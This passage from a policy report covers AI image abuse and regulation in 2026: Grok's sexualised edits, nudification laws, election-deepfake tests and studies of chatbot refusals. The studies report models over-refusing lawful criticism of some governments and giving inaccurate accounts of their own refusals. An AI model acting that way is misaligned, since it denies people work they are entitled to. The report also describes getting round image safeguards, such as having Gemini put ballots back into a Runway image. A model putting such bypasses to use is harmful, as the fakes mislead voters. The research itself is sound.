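The statute is part of the difficulty. According to the law firm Katten, the Act treats an AI picture shared on a social network like any other post, but does not cover a chatbot that lets users interact only with the chatbot itself, does not search several websites or databases, and cannot generate pornography. A private service that could put strangers in bikinis but could not show them naked might therefore fall outside the Act.

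Ofcom also lacks a quick way to make a company stop. Griffiths (2026), who runs Ofcom's online safety work, explains why in *Online Safety Act*, an October 2026 letter to a House of Lords committee. A court must approve any order to block a site or cut off its payments, and Ofcom needs roughly as much evidence for an interim order as for a full one. It also cannot start the process against a service that has stopped breaking the rules, even one that could easily start again. Griffiths suggests that Parliament might let Ofcom itself order a company to take interim action in urgent cases, with suitable limits. Such a power would have been useful in the first week of January, when each day's delay meant hundreds of thousands more images. The limits matter because the power would also let a regulator suppress content before anyone had proved that it was unlawful.

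The European Commission opened its own case in late January under the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to identify and reduce the risks their services create. Vergnolle reports that X had published three annual risk reports, none of which mentioned Grok. One classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that Grok was either part of X or closely enough related that X should have assessed it. The Commission had not decided the case by December 3, 2026. Vergnolle worries that if the Commission can't enforce the law against images of child abuse, which are most clearly illegal, it will do worse with disinformation.

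### American law

The main federal statute in the United States is the Take It Down Act. Since May 19, 2025, it has been a crime under the act to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent, including an AI-made image that a reasonable person could not tell from a real one. Since May 19, 2026, platforms have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the removal rule.

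The Act would have done little about most of what Grok posted. It covers nudity and sexual acts, so a bikini picture generally falls outside it, and the removal rule was not yet in force in January 2026. Prosecutors would also have had to show who knowingly published each picture, which is difficult when a user typed the request and xAI's chatbot posted the result. The Act also does not punish someone who makes a picture and keeps it private. In English law, creating an intimate image of an adult without consent has been an offence since February 2026.

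The 48-hour rule gives victims a free remedy that doesn't require them to identify the person responsible. It also creates an incentive for collateral censorship, because platforms face penalties for ignoring a valid request but not for removing a lawful picture in good faith.

Minnesota regulated the tools themselves with the first state ban on nudification technology, which legislators approved by 197 votes to 1 and which took effect on August 1, 2026. The law bars website operators and software developers from letting users create realistic images of an identifiable person that show an intimate body part not shown in the original photograph, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). The maximum civil penalty is $500,000, and victims can sue for damages, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI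 Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026).

xAI sued the state five days before the law took effect. It argued that the ban was too broad and restricted speech because of its content, which would usually bring strict scrutiny. TechSpot reports its complaint that the law could cover shirtless men and harmless swimwear, and that a company whose users made 100,000 forbidden images would owe $50 billion. The point about swimwear seems weak if the law applies only when a picture shows an intimate body part, though much depends on how a court reads that phrase.

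The complaint about penalties is stronger. If a service made half a cent of profit on each picture, as in the earlier copyright example, and each forbidden picture cost it $500,000, it would lose money by answering any request with more than a 1 in 100 million chance of producing one. No filter is that reliable. A court could impose far less than the maximum penalty on a developer that had tried hard to prevent such pictures, but a company deciding what to block cannot count on that. According to MPR News (2026), xAI said it would suspend features for Minnesota users because it feared fines. Some of those users presumably wanted the features for harmless purposes.

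The courts have not settled whether the law is constitutional. Judge Donovan Frank refused to block it on July 31, the day before it took effect, and again on September 4. According to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026), the judge thought xAI did not really fear irreparable harm, since it had waited almost three months after the law passed. He also found that the balance of harms tipped "steeply in favor of the State". Miller (2026) reports in *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI 'nudify' law during appeal* that the judge also refused to suspend the law during xAI's appeal. But on October 2, after Minnesota had been able to enforce the law for two months, the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit suspended it in a one-sentence order that gave no reasons.

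According to eWeek's *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok*, xAI's own policies already ban some of the conduct that the law covers. For that conduct, the law stops xAI from dropping its rules and penalizes the company if it fails to uphold them. Minnesotans lost that assurance when the appeals court acted, although xAI says Grok's image generator has "rigorous protections" against such pictures.

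### xAI's suits against its users

xAI has also turned to the courts itself. Reuters reported on July 15, 2026, twelve days before xAI sued Minnesota, that the company was suing a Grok user over sexualised deepfakes. By October it had begun suing users who, it alleges, got round Grok's technical blocks to make sexual images of people without their consent.

These suits avoid one of the main obstacles to private enforcement, which is that a woman who finds a fake picture of herself often can't tell who made it. A developer may have the maker's account details, payment records and prompts. If a few well-publicised cases persuade users that xAI can find them, the suits may deter people the blocks don't stop.

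However, the developer decides whom to sue and keeps any damages unless it chooses to pass them on. The suits also help xAI argue that users who defeat its safeguards are responsible, but that argument works only where there were safeguards to defeat. A man who asked Grok's account to undress a colleague on January 3 did not have to bypass any, so a suit of this kind would not help the colleague. She would have to sue him herself, or sue xAI for letting him do it. At least one complaint makes such a claim against xAI, alleging that the company lacked "industry-standard guardrails".

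### The European ban

The European Parliament approved a ban on nudification in June 2026 as an amendment to the AI Act, and it has applied since December 2. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes the text, which bars anyone from marketing, putting into service or using an AI system that generates realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexually explicit activities without that person's explicit consent. A parallel clause covers child sexual abuse material. Companies that break the rule face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

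The ban covers making an image as well as publishing it, so it protects a woman even if the picture of her never leaves someone's laptop. Its requirements for general image services are less clear. Every such service occasionally lets a prohibited image through, so the important question is how good its safeguards must be. Critics complain that the law does not define which safeguards are reasonable and adequate. The Commission has published draft guidelines, but its consultation on them runs until January 8, 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026), a Swedish news report. Until the Commission finishes them, a cautious developer may also block swimwear and medical illustrations.

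There is no such uncertainty about dedicated nudification sites, since undressing people is their whole business. Yet nine of the ten leading sites were still online in the EU on the afternoon the ban took effect, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026). The tenth, governed by Estonian law, appeared to have gone. Researchers at the German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation found that the sites had drawn more than 38 million visits in October, over six million of them from the EU. Green members of the European Parliament, who want tougher enforcement, commissioned the research, but anyone can check whether a website is online. One of them, Lena Schilling, who has been a target of deepfakes, compared the ban to "a speed limit without speed cameras".

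A single day is too short to judge any law. The Commission has started with companies it can easily reach, sending Apple, Google and Meta formal requests for information on how they keep nudification tools from spreading. This is sensible if the sites depend on app stores, search results and advertisements for customers, because a company with no assets in Europe can ignore a fine more easily than it can replace its customers.

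### How long each route took

The table measures each step from December 29, 2025, when X introduced the editing feature.

| Step | Time taken | What it had stopped by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| X limits Grok's image creation to paying users | 11 days | Most of the volume, but not requests from subscribers |
| Indonesia blocks Grok | 12 days | All use of Grok there for some weeks, including lawful use |
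| Ofcom opens its investigation | 14 days | No decision on Grok's images |
| X blocks revealing edits of real people | 16 days | Most bikini edits by Grok's public account, but not edits in the app |
| European Commission opens its case | About 4 weeks | No decision |
| Minnesota's ban takes effect | 7 months | Some features for Minnesota users, if xAI did as it said; on hold since October 2 |
| EU ban applies | 11 months | Possibly one of the ten leading nudification sites |

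X's own measures reduced the number of images fastest, but X adopted them under legal pressure. It limited Grok to paying users at about the time Ofcom's deadline expired, and it introduced the wider block two days after Ofcom opened its investigation and four days after Indonesia cut off access. Officials in India, Malaysia and the United States had also begun inquiries. Public anger was growing too, so nobody outside the company can tell how much each pressure mattered. No regulator had fined X or found that it had broken the law by allowing Grok's images. The prospect of enforcement seems to have achieved more in two weeks than the formal proceedings did in the rest of the year.

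Even so, two weeks was too long, because Grok had posted more than 4.4 million images by January 8 and people could save copies before anyone deleted the originals. The women whom ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused to undress were better off, because they never had to find the picture, report it or wait for a regulator. That protection depends on developers wanting to provide it. A nudification site would lose all its customers if it refused such requests, so only a law is likely to restrain its owners.

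## Fake election images

Fake pictures of politicians are harder to regulate than sexual deepfakes because some are jokes rather than lies, and the legislators who write the laws are among the targets of those jokes. Since August 2025, federal judges have ruled against election-deepfake laws in California and Montana. That leaves developers to decide much of what is restricted, and their rules on election images differed between products in 2026 and changed during the campaign.

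### The Brennan Center's tests

The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, tested popular AI systems on election disinformation between February and August 2026 and repeated part of the test in October. Abdiaziz Ahmed, who helped run the tests, describes them in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (2026).

The researchers first posed as people sympathetic to conspiracy theories, drawing on the social media feeds of real election deniers. They put false claims to six chatbots in text, such as that voting machines were rigged or that noncitizens voted in large numbers. All six rejected every claim, even when pressed. Lawrence Norden, one of the study's authors, told Hendrix (2026) in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* that he had feared the chatbots would give in because they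 tend to flatter their users. However, one answer in three contained a factual error. Claude, for instance, said that officials count ballots only when party observers are present, which no state requires.

A chatbot that disputes a false claim still answers the question, so the user loses very little from this kind of restraint. With images, the developer has to decide whether to let the tool produce the fake at all, and the safeguards against fake images were much weaker.

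The researchers asked the chatbots how to word requests for convincing fakes, and all of them helped. When the researchers then asked for a hundred ready-made prompts that would work in any tool, most chatbots refused because the prompts would help spread disinformation. Grok wrote the prompts, with a note that its rules did not list election disinformation as a disallowed activity. Every tool the researchers then tried produced convincing fake images, video or audio. One image showed a person stuffing a stack of mail ballots into a drop box, and another showed a raid on a voter registration drive. Norden said the tools often added details nobody had requested, such as government seals and real officials.

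Some safeguards failed because a company applied them in one mode of a product and not in another. In tests described in *The Second AI Election* (Norden and Harris, 2026), a slower version of ChatGPT refused to make a fake Homeland Security memo, offered a copy marked as fictional, and would not remove the mark. The fast version removed the mark on request. Norden and Harris conclude that users can easily get around the election safeguards of all six models tested.

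In October, the researchers reran their image prompts on six image generators. The table combines Ahmed's account with a summary in EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026).

| Product | First round | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Occasionally made realistic fakes; the fast version removed the "fictional" mark from the memo | Answered election-fraud prompts with cartoons; the fast version drew the memo as a cartoon and the slower one refused |
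| Meta AI | Refused in April to make a fake executive order on mail voting | Made the order, with some garbled text |
| Gemini | Put a visible watermark on its images | Made more realistic images with no visible watermark, though an invisible one remained |
| The other three | Made fake election material | Little change |

The Center published these results in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever* (Ahmed and Doyle 2026). The title describes two of the six products. ChatGPT became much stricter, which shows that a company can tighten its rules on election images within months.

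Google's removal of the visible watermark matters more because chatbots are poor at recognising fakes. The researchers asked chatbots whether the fake material was authentic, and most got it wrong, even with images they had made themselves. Since August 2, 2026, the California AI Transparency Act has required companies to put provenance data in the images their systems generate. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* that most chatbots do not check for this data. Norden explained that the law does not require companies to make their labels readable by other companies' tools. He said Gemini did read the data when the Center tested it after August 2, and became better at spotting fakes and less confident in its answers.

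### Partial refusals

Image tools often refused only part of the researchers' requests, producing most of the scene but leaving out the detail that made it incriminating. When the researchers asked for a picture of someone tampering with mail ballots, Runway's generator drew the scene but replaced the ballots with ordinary mail. They uploaded the image to Gemini and asked it to put the ballots back, and it did.

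This is the same technique that gives a user a generic cartoon boy instead of Bart Simpson, but it works less well here. Removing Bart takes away most of what the user wanted, whereas removing the ballots still leaves a realistic person and setting that need only one small edit. Neither company sees the whole plan, and the second request looks less suspicious than the first because the user can ask to replace letters with ballots without mentioning fraud.

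Ahmed thinks an outright refusal may therefore be better in some cases. It gives the user no half-finished fake to take elsewhere. It is also more honest, because a user who gets ordinary mail instead of ballots may not know that the company has restricted anything and so has no reason to complain.

An outright refusal turns away people with innocent purposes, such as a teacher who wants a picture for a lesson on how mail voting works and would have been happy with the altered version. A refusal from Runway alone would not have achieved much either, because every tool in the study made convincing fakes and the researchers could have started with a different one. Outright refusals prevent fakes only if the other popular services also refuse, both to draw the scene and to finish one begun elsewhere.

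### NewsGuard's test and the limits of small tests

NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d'images d'OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026) seems to contradict the Brennan Center's good result for ChatGPT. The company, which rates the reliability of news sites, reported in October that OpenAI's new image generator produced images spreading false claims about midterm candidates in 80% of cases.

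Both findings may be right. The Brennan Center asked mainly for evidence of election fraud, such as ballots and government memos, while NewsGuard asked for false and disparaging pictures of candidates. A rule that turns pictures of ballot boxes into cartoons may not block pictures of an invented scandal. NewsGuard also tested a new generator, and the Brennan Center may have tested an older one. NewsGuard sells safety services to AI companies, so it gains when their safeguards look inadequate, but others can easily check the images.

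The precision of the 80% figure depends on the number of prompts tested. In an earlier test, NewsGuard tried 20 prompts based on false news stories on each of three tools. Grok produced a usable fake for 16 of them, Midjourney for nine and OpenAI's DALL·E for two. With so few prompts, sampling error alone means that Grok's true rate on prompts of that kind could be anywhere from about 58% to 92%, and DALL·E's from about 3% to 30%. The test shows that DALL·E was stricter than Grok, but it does not give a reliable rate for either. The rate for OpenAI's generators rose sharply between the two tests, from 10% to 80%, but part of the rise may be due to the different prompts used.

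OpenAI's rules also changed between the two tests. Columbia Journalism Review reports that the company loosened its restrictions on images in 2025. Researchers at the Tow Center, a journalism institute, asked six generators to show fifteen politicians and other public figures at the scene of a protest. Grok allowed every request, ChatGPT allowed about half of the figures, and Sora, OpenAI's video app, was highly restrictive. OpenAI also makes ChatGPT, so much of the difference between tools is a matter of policy.

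Small tests are better at showing that a tool can produce a particular fake than at showing that the tool has changed. Image tools can respond differently to the same prompt on different days, so Meta AI's fake executive order might reflect a new policy or only chance. If a tool refuses a prompt half the time, there is a one-in-four chance that it will refuse in April and accept in October even if the company changes nothing. ChatGPT's move to cartoons is better evidence of change because it appeared consistently across the election-fraud prompts.

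The prompts also come from researchers trying to get fakes, so the results don't measure how often ordinary users ask for them. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Fake Image Factories* found in 2024 that four image tools created election disinformation in 41% of cases when given 40 prompts written for that purpose. A service that refused every picture of a politician would get a perfect score on such a test. To measure wrongful refusals, the researchers would also have to request satire and news illustrations and count how many the tools declined.

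### Two California laws

The leading case on election deepfakes began with a parody of a campaign advertisement for Kamala Harris, then the US vice president. Christopher Kohls, who posts political videos as "Mr Reagan", published it in July 2024 and labelled it as parody. In the video, an AI imitation of Harris's voice calls her "the ultimate diversity hire". California's governor, Gavin Newsom, denounced the video, and on September 17 he signed two bills against deceptive election content. Kohls sued the same day, according to *Kohls v. Bonta*, a page by his lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute. X and the satirical website The Babylon Bee later sued as well.

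The first law, AB 2655, required large platforms to remove or label deceptive election content and to let people report it. In August 2025, Judge John Mendez held that Section 230 overrode the law because it would make platforms responsible for what their users post. This reasoning would protect X if a user posted a fake video there, but it might not protect a developer whose own model made the video.

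The second law, AB 2839, applied to people who distributed such content. It covered realistic fake images, video and audio that showed a candidate doing or saying something they never did or said, if the content was likely to harm the candidate's reputation or chances of winning. It also covered fakes about ballots, voting machines and election officials that were likely to undermine confidence in the result. Anyone who received the content could sue for damages.

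In *Kohls v. Bonta*, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California struck down AB 2839 on August 29, 2025. Judge Mendez first found that the law discriminated by subject, because it applied only to candidates, officials and voting. It also discriminated by viewpoint. It could prohibit a fake video of a candidate kicking a dog, but not one of the same candidate rescuing a dog, which would help the campaign. The law further discriminated between speakers by letting candidates post labelled fakes of themselves under easier rules. Together, these distinctions required strict scrutiny.

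California replied that the law resembled long-accepted laws against defamation and fraud, but the judge disagreed. Defamation law lets a person sue over harm to his own reputation, whereas AB 2839 covered content that was only likely to cause harm and let almost any viewer "act as a censorship czar". Fraud requires that someone rely on the lie and be harmed by it, but AB 2839 required neither.

California passed the first part of strict scrutiny by showing a compelling interest. The judge accepted that deepfakes can mislead voters and cited robocalls before the 2024 New Hampshire primary in which a voice resembling President Biden's told people not to vote.

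The law failed on the second part, the least restrictive means, because the state had narrower options. It could have prohibited only false statements about the time, place or manner of voting, or lies that actually intimidate voters. It could have allowed only candidates who were harmed to sue. Existing laws on defamation, privacy and copyright already covered some fakes, and the state could pay for public education or rely on other people to correct falsehoods. California's expert argued that deepfakes spread too quickly for corrections to work. The plaintiffs' expert answered that Grok and X's crowd-written Community Notes were already correcting them at scale, and the judge found that California had not proved such methods inadequate.

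The Brennan Center's later results weaken part of that answer. If most chatbots can't recognise an AI-made image, a voter who asks one about a fake picture may be told it is real. The results do not affect Community Notes, which people write, or the state's other options, so the judge could probably have reached the same decision without relying on Grok.

AB 2839 allowed satire if it carried a label saying it had been manipulated for that purpose. The label had to meet a minimum size, which in many cases would have made the text fill the entire screen. The judge treated the label requirement as compelled speech and wrote that "a mandatory disclaimer for parody or satire would kill the joke". California could not solve the problem by promising to leave obvious parody alone, because it had conceded that a voter might mistake the Harris video for a real one. The judge also held that the law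 was too vague.

California appealed to the Ninth Circuit on September 19, 2025, and filed its opening brief in January 2026. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute lists the plaintiffs' brief of March 11, 2026 as the latest filing. By the institute's account, the plaintiffs defend the Section 230 ruling on AB 2655 and argue that the law would violate the First Amendment anyway, because it makes platforms remove speech for its political content.

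### Montana, Minnesota and South Korea

Kohls sued before California could enforce either law against him. In Montana, a political action committee had already been accused of breaking the state's new law on election deepfakes. According to Hansen's *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment*, Judge Susan Watters ruled for the committee under the First Amendment in September 2026, about six weeks before the midterms, when the law might have affected a campaign.

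Minnesota's election deepfake law, which is separate from the state's ban on nudification, is still in force. Since 2023 it has been a crime there to share a deepfake near an election without the consent of the person shown, if the aim is to hurt a candidate or influence the result. Kohls and a state legislator challenged the law in September 2024, and a federal judge refused to suspend it in January 2025. The judge thought the law probably did not apply to Kohls's labelled parodies and that the legislator had waited too long to sue.

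X has also challenged the Minnesota law. Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law* reports that the state's attorney general, Keith Ellison, asked the judge to dismiss X's amended complaint because X had not shown a credible threat of prosecution. Federal courts can hear such a challenge only if the challenger faces a real risk of harm. If Ellison wins, the law may remain in place without any court deciding whether it is constitutional. Despite the state's argument, a cautious platform might still remove lawful satire to avoid becoming the test case.

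South Korea, which has no equivalent of American strict scrutiny for political speech, has enforced a much broader law. Since January 2024, it has banned realistic deepfakes in election campaigning for the 90 days before a vote, even if they are labeled. Offenders face up to seven years in prison. Before the parliamentary election of April 2024, the National Election Commission acted on nearly 400 posts, mostly by having them deleted. It acted fast enough to matter before voting ended, which American lawsuits rarely do. But the number of deletions doesn't show how many of the posts would have misled anyone, and a ban that includes labeled deepfakes also covers a parody like Kohls's.

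### AI fakes in the 2026 midterms

The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had identified 220 AI-generated advertisements by October 2026, with more than $137 million spent on them, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 cycle. According to *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026), by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, the project considered even this an underestimate because AI is hard to detect. One advertisement showed a Republican candidate for governor embracing Hillary Clinton. Another showed Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic candidate for the Senate, laughing at a card that read "Death to America". Walker (2026), in *More Than $137 Million Has Been Spent on AI-Generated Political Ads*, reports that most of the advertisements came from Republican campaigns and put Democrats in fictional scenes. Solender (2026), in *The AI attack-ad nightmare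 is coming true*, mentions others featuring defaced Bibles and expensive dinners.

The advertisements seem to have had little effect on the results. Javaid (2026) reports in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* that Republicans suffered heavy losses. James Talarico, a Democrat and one of the year's most deepfaked candidates, won a Senate seat in Texas. Republican strategists told her that campaigns were still learning how to use AI.

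However, election results are weak evidence about persuasion. Talarico might have won by more without the fakes, and only a comparison of similar voters who did and did not see them could show whether he lost votes. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026), which reports on a meeting of researchers just before the vote, still lists the technology's effectiveness as an open question.

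It is also unclear how much of the year's disinformation needed AI. By October 26, NewsGuard had found 32 false claims about the midterms in 432 places across 12 platforms, but EconoTimes points out that the count does not establish that all of them were AI-generated. Restricting image generators does not stop older methods, such as taking real pictures out of context. After the 2024 election, experts told PolitiFact that most viral falsehoods had relied on such methods.

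Developers clearly failed in one case. On October 20, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video linked to Russia and probably generated by AI falsely accused Talarico of misconduct. Google's and Microsoft's AI tools then repeated its false claims to users, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. The chatbots in the Brennan Center's study had rejected old conspiracy theories that many fact-checkers had already answered, but chatbots had no such fact-checks to draw on for an accusation that was a few days old. A Texas court would have had trouble reaching the video's makers, whereas Google and Microsoft could correct their own products.

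### What a developer may refuse and a state may not forbid

Judge Mendez's ruling limits California but not OpenAI. A developer may still refuse to imitate Kamala Harris's voice, even though California could not punish Kohls for publishing an imitation.

Supporters of restriction can argue that developers' restraint is necessary. If the constitution prevents states from banning most election deepfakes, and a court cannot undo a vote, then developers may be the only ones able to stop a fake in time. Ahmed wants them to treat election content as a category requiring extra caution. The argument is strongest for fakes that appear in the last days of a campaign or come from abroad, since lawsuits work badly against both. It is weaker as a defence of broad rules, because nobody has shown that AI fakes changed many votes in 2024 or 2026.

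Satirists can answer that a refusal may stop a parody just as a ban does, and without a hearing. OpenAI said it rejected more than 250,000 requests for pictures of the candidates in the month before the 2024 election. It did not say how many were attempts to deceive. If 2% were, the company stopped about 5,000 deceptive pictures and 245,000 others, including any satire. The judge objected to AB 2839 because it suppressed lawful satire along with lies, and the same objection applies to a rule against drawing any candidate.

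A refusal is not exactly like a ban, because it carries no damages and Kohls could have used another service or hired an impressionist. Liars can also switch services, so a refusal by only one company does little to harm satire or protect voters. Refusals by every major company would have more of both effects and come close to the ban that the judge rejected.

Voters also cannot count on developers to keep their rules. In early 2024, the main AI companies signed an agreement in Munich to protect elections from deceptive AI. Norden told Hendrix that the agreement's website seemed to be gone and that he knew of no recent reporting on whether they had kept their promises. He thinks a changed political climate has let the companies ignore the subject.

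Developers could still ask, as the judge did, whether a narrower rule would work. They can refuse to produce false information about when and where to vote, which the judge suggested even a state might prohibit. They can also act against accounts that misuse their tools instead of refusing whole subjects, which would not restrict satirists. In October 2026, OpenAI said it had stopped Iranian operatives who had used ChatGPT to help place almost 100 fabricated news stories under the names of seven made-up reporters.

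ChatGPT's cartoons are a reasonable compromise for ballots and government memos. A user can still make fun of election officials, but the picture doesn't look like evidence. The same rule would work badly for imitations of candidates. Kohls's joke depended on a voice that sounded like Harris, so a cartoon voice would have spoiled it, just as California's label would have.

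## Criticism of governments and other political speech

Most political criticism does not deceive voters the way a fake video of a candidate can. Australian law lets a woman in Brisbane print and hand out a flyer attacking the Chinese government. If she asked a chatbot to write the flyer and it refused, the refusal would add a restriction that the law does not impose rather than replace legal enforcement, because no court would punish her.

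A chatbot can limit criticism by refusing a request, slanting its answer, or omitting facts. A slanted answer might be a flyer that defends the government instead of criticizing it, and an omission might be a flyer about the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989 that never mentions the killings. Refusals are the most visible of the three, and researchers can count them. They have to compare answers about different governments to detect slant, and know what a full answer would contain to detect an omission.

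### Ten models and ten governments

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) compares how ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI respond to requests about different governments. The Board is a group of outside experts who rule on Meta's decisions about posts, and Meta funds it through a trust.

In March 2026, the researchers sent each model seven kinds of request in English: a protest flyer, a satirical limerick, three yes-or-no opinions, an argument justifying violence and a limerick depicting violence. The requests concerned ten places and four targets in each, such as a named leader or the government as a whole. Five places (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities. The other five (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States) have no such laws or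 rarely enforce them. The researchers made each request five times and received 13,524 responses.

The models refused 34% of requests for critical flyers and limericks about the restrictive places and 14% of those about the permissive ones. After allowing for differences between models, places and targets, the Board estimated that the odds of a refusal were 8.6 times as high for the restrictive places. The sample had only ten places, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 27. *Chilling Political Dissent* (Calvert, 2026) reports a refusal rate of 45% for China. CounterVortex's *AI chatbots shill for repressive regimes* lists Thailand, Cambodia and Saudi Arabia as the other places with the four highest rates.

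Refusal rates differ widely between models, which the averages do not show. The table gives the rates for flyers and limericks for eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the Board shortens to Claude Sonnet 4.

| Model | Permissive places | Restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
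| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced all five requested flyers criticising Donald Trump and all five criticising King Charles III. It refused all five requests for each of Xi Jinping, the king of Thailand and the Saudi crown prince.

The gap did not extend to the other requests. The models declined 41% of requests for opinions in both groups of places, and more than 90% of requests involving violence. When they gave opinions, however, they were more likely to say that users should support the permissive governments and that there was no good reason to protest against the restrictive ones.

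These results apply to the underlying models, which other companies build into their own products. A consumer chatbot may behave differently. The researchers used the models through Google's and Microsoft's cloud services, turned off the optional filters and told every model to follow the user's instructions exactly. Several of the developers have since released newer models.

### Legal caution or learned association

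The Oversight Board could not determine the cause of the gap because it examined only the models' outputs. Developers may have trained their models to comply with laws against insulting rulers, or the models may have learned the association on their own from text in which criticism of the Thai king often appears beside reports of arrests.

Some refusals sounded like legal caution. Gemini 3 Pro replied to a request sent from Australia that it could not violate lèse-majesté laws, which make it a crime to insult a monarch. But a model's explanation of its own behaviour is poor evidence of the cause. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined to make a flyer about Turkey's president, replying that it did not make them about any political figure, "regardless of country", but it did make one about Trump.

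The pattern of refusals across countries is better evidence, and legal caution explains it poorly. Taiwan does not punish people for criticising its president, but requests about it had the fifth-highest refusal rate, above those about Turkey, which does. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of the requests about Taiwan and 7.5% of those about the other permissive places. A likely reason is that Taiwan often appears in training text as a delicate subject because China claims it. Google's two models also behaved very differently, although the company faces the same laws for both. The Board suspects that weaker differences come from training data and that more consistent behaviour comes from later training in how to respond.

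A study published in *Nature* in May 2026 suggests how training text could have this effect. *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (Tang, 2026) reports that the researchers asked ChatGPT whether China is a democracy. It answered in English that people do not generally consider China one, but in Chinese it said that this depends on the definition of democracy. The researchers concluded that text shaped by governments can influence American models, but they found no evidence that any government had done this on purpose.

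Another possible cause is concern for the user's safety. Of the 232 answers saying there was no good reason to protest against a restrictive government, 57% mentioned risk in their explanations, compared with 12% of the 145 such answers about permissive governments. The concern is reasonable, since someone in Bangkok could go to prison for handing out the flyer. But a warning on the flyer would inform her just as well, and she probably understands the danger better than the model does.

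*Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) tries to distinguish safety from censorship by masking the political purpose of a prompt and measuring whether the refusal rate falls. If it does, the politics probably caused some of the refusals. The method works best for harmless requests, because masking can also hide a real danger. For example, a plan to storm a ministry might become a plan to enter a building.

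Researchers could test whether a model refuses because of local law by changing where the user appears to be. A model that refused to write the flyer for a user in Bangkok but wrote it for one in Brisbane would probably be following Thai law. The Board could not make this comparison because it sent every request from Australia. Researchers could also invent a kingdom and vary only whether insulting its king is a crime.

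What a developer can do about the problem depends on its cause. Suzor, writing as a member of the Board in *An Export We Don’t Want*, says that inadequate checking by companies could explain many of the effects without any deliberate censorship. If so, nobody intended to make it hard for Australians to criticise the Thai king, and the remedy is to test for such gaps before release.

The Board also wants developers to tell users when a law or a government's request has influenced a refusal. This would help where a company has adopted a rule, but a company can't accurately report an association it doesn't know its model has learned. A social network can obey a restrictive law by hiding a post in Thailand while leaving it visible in Australia, whereas a refusal learned in training normally applies everywhere.

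### The Future of Free Speech audits

The Future of Free Speech, which ran the 33-country survey on AI rules, has tested chatbots on a wider range of controversial subjects. In its first test, in February 2024, the chatbots refused more than 40% of prompts asking for arguments on controversial questions. The think tank also found that the companies' usage rules were often broad and vague. When it repeated the test in April 2025, some models had become more open.

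By October 2025, outright refusals had become rare. For that year's second report, *"That Violates My Policies"*, Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and colleagues (2025) gave each of eight models 64 lawful but controversial prompts. They combined the results with a review of each company's policies, openness about training and support for users to give each model an overall score for what they call its free-speech culture.

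| Model | Overall score |
|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 65.2% |
| GPT-5 | 60.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58.4% |
| Llama 4 | 57.9% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 45.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 31.5% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 21.9% |

These scores measure more than how often a model answers. Grok 4 had a perfect result on the prompts but lost points elsewhere. The models from Meta and Mistral were also among the three that responded most openly, but they ranked fifth and sixth overall. Someone who only wants help with an unpopular argument would learn more from the prompt results than from the ranking. The prompt results are also approximate, because a model that complied with all 64 prompts could still fail on nearly one in twenty similar prompts.

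The audit also found some "soft moderation", in which a model doesn't refuse a request but argues against the position it was asked to defend. For example, a student who asks for the best case for closing the borders might receive a case for keeping them open. Most models were also more willing to write an abstract argument than a social media post making the same point. The researchers think companies may be warier of content that users can publish immediately.

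Llama 4 did well on the think tank's prompts, but Llama 4 Maverick refused 30% of the Oversight Board's requests for criticism of restrictive governments. The two tests used different methods, but the results most likely differ because the tests covered different subjects. A developer can make a model more likely to argue about immigration or abortion without checking whether it will criticize the king of Cambodia.

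Both organisations count refusals against a model, which is fair when the request is lawful and harmless. The scores do not measure a model's general quality. Grok 4 Fast, for example, never refused to criticise a government, but it also wrote violent satire about the authorities in 35% of the Board's tests, more often than any other model.

### Human rights law as a yardstick

Both organisations judge companies by international human rights law. Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects the right to seek, receive and impart information. A state may restrict that right only through a clear law that serves a legitimate aim, such as protecting other people's rights or public order, and only as far as is necessary and proportionate. Political criticism receives especially strong protection.

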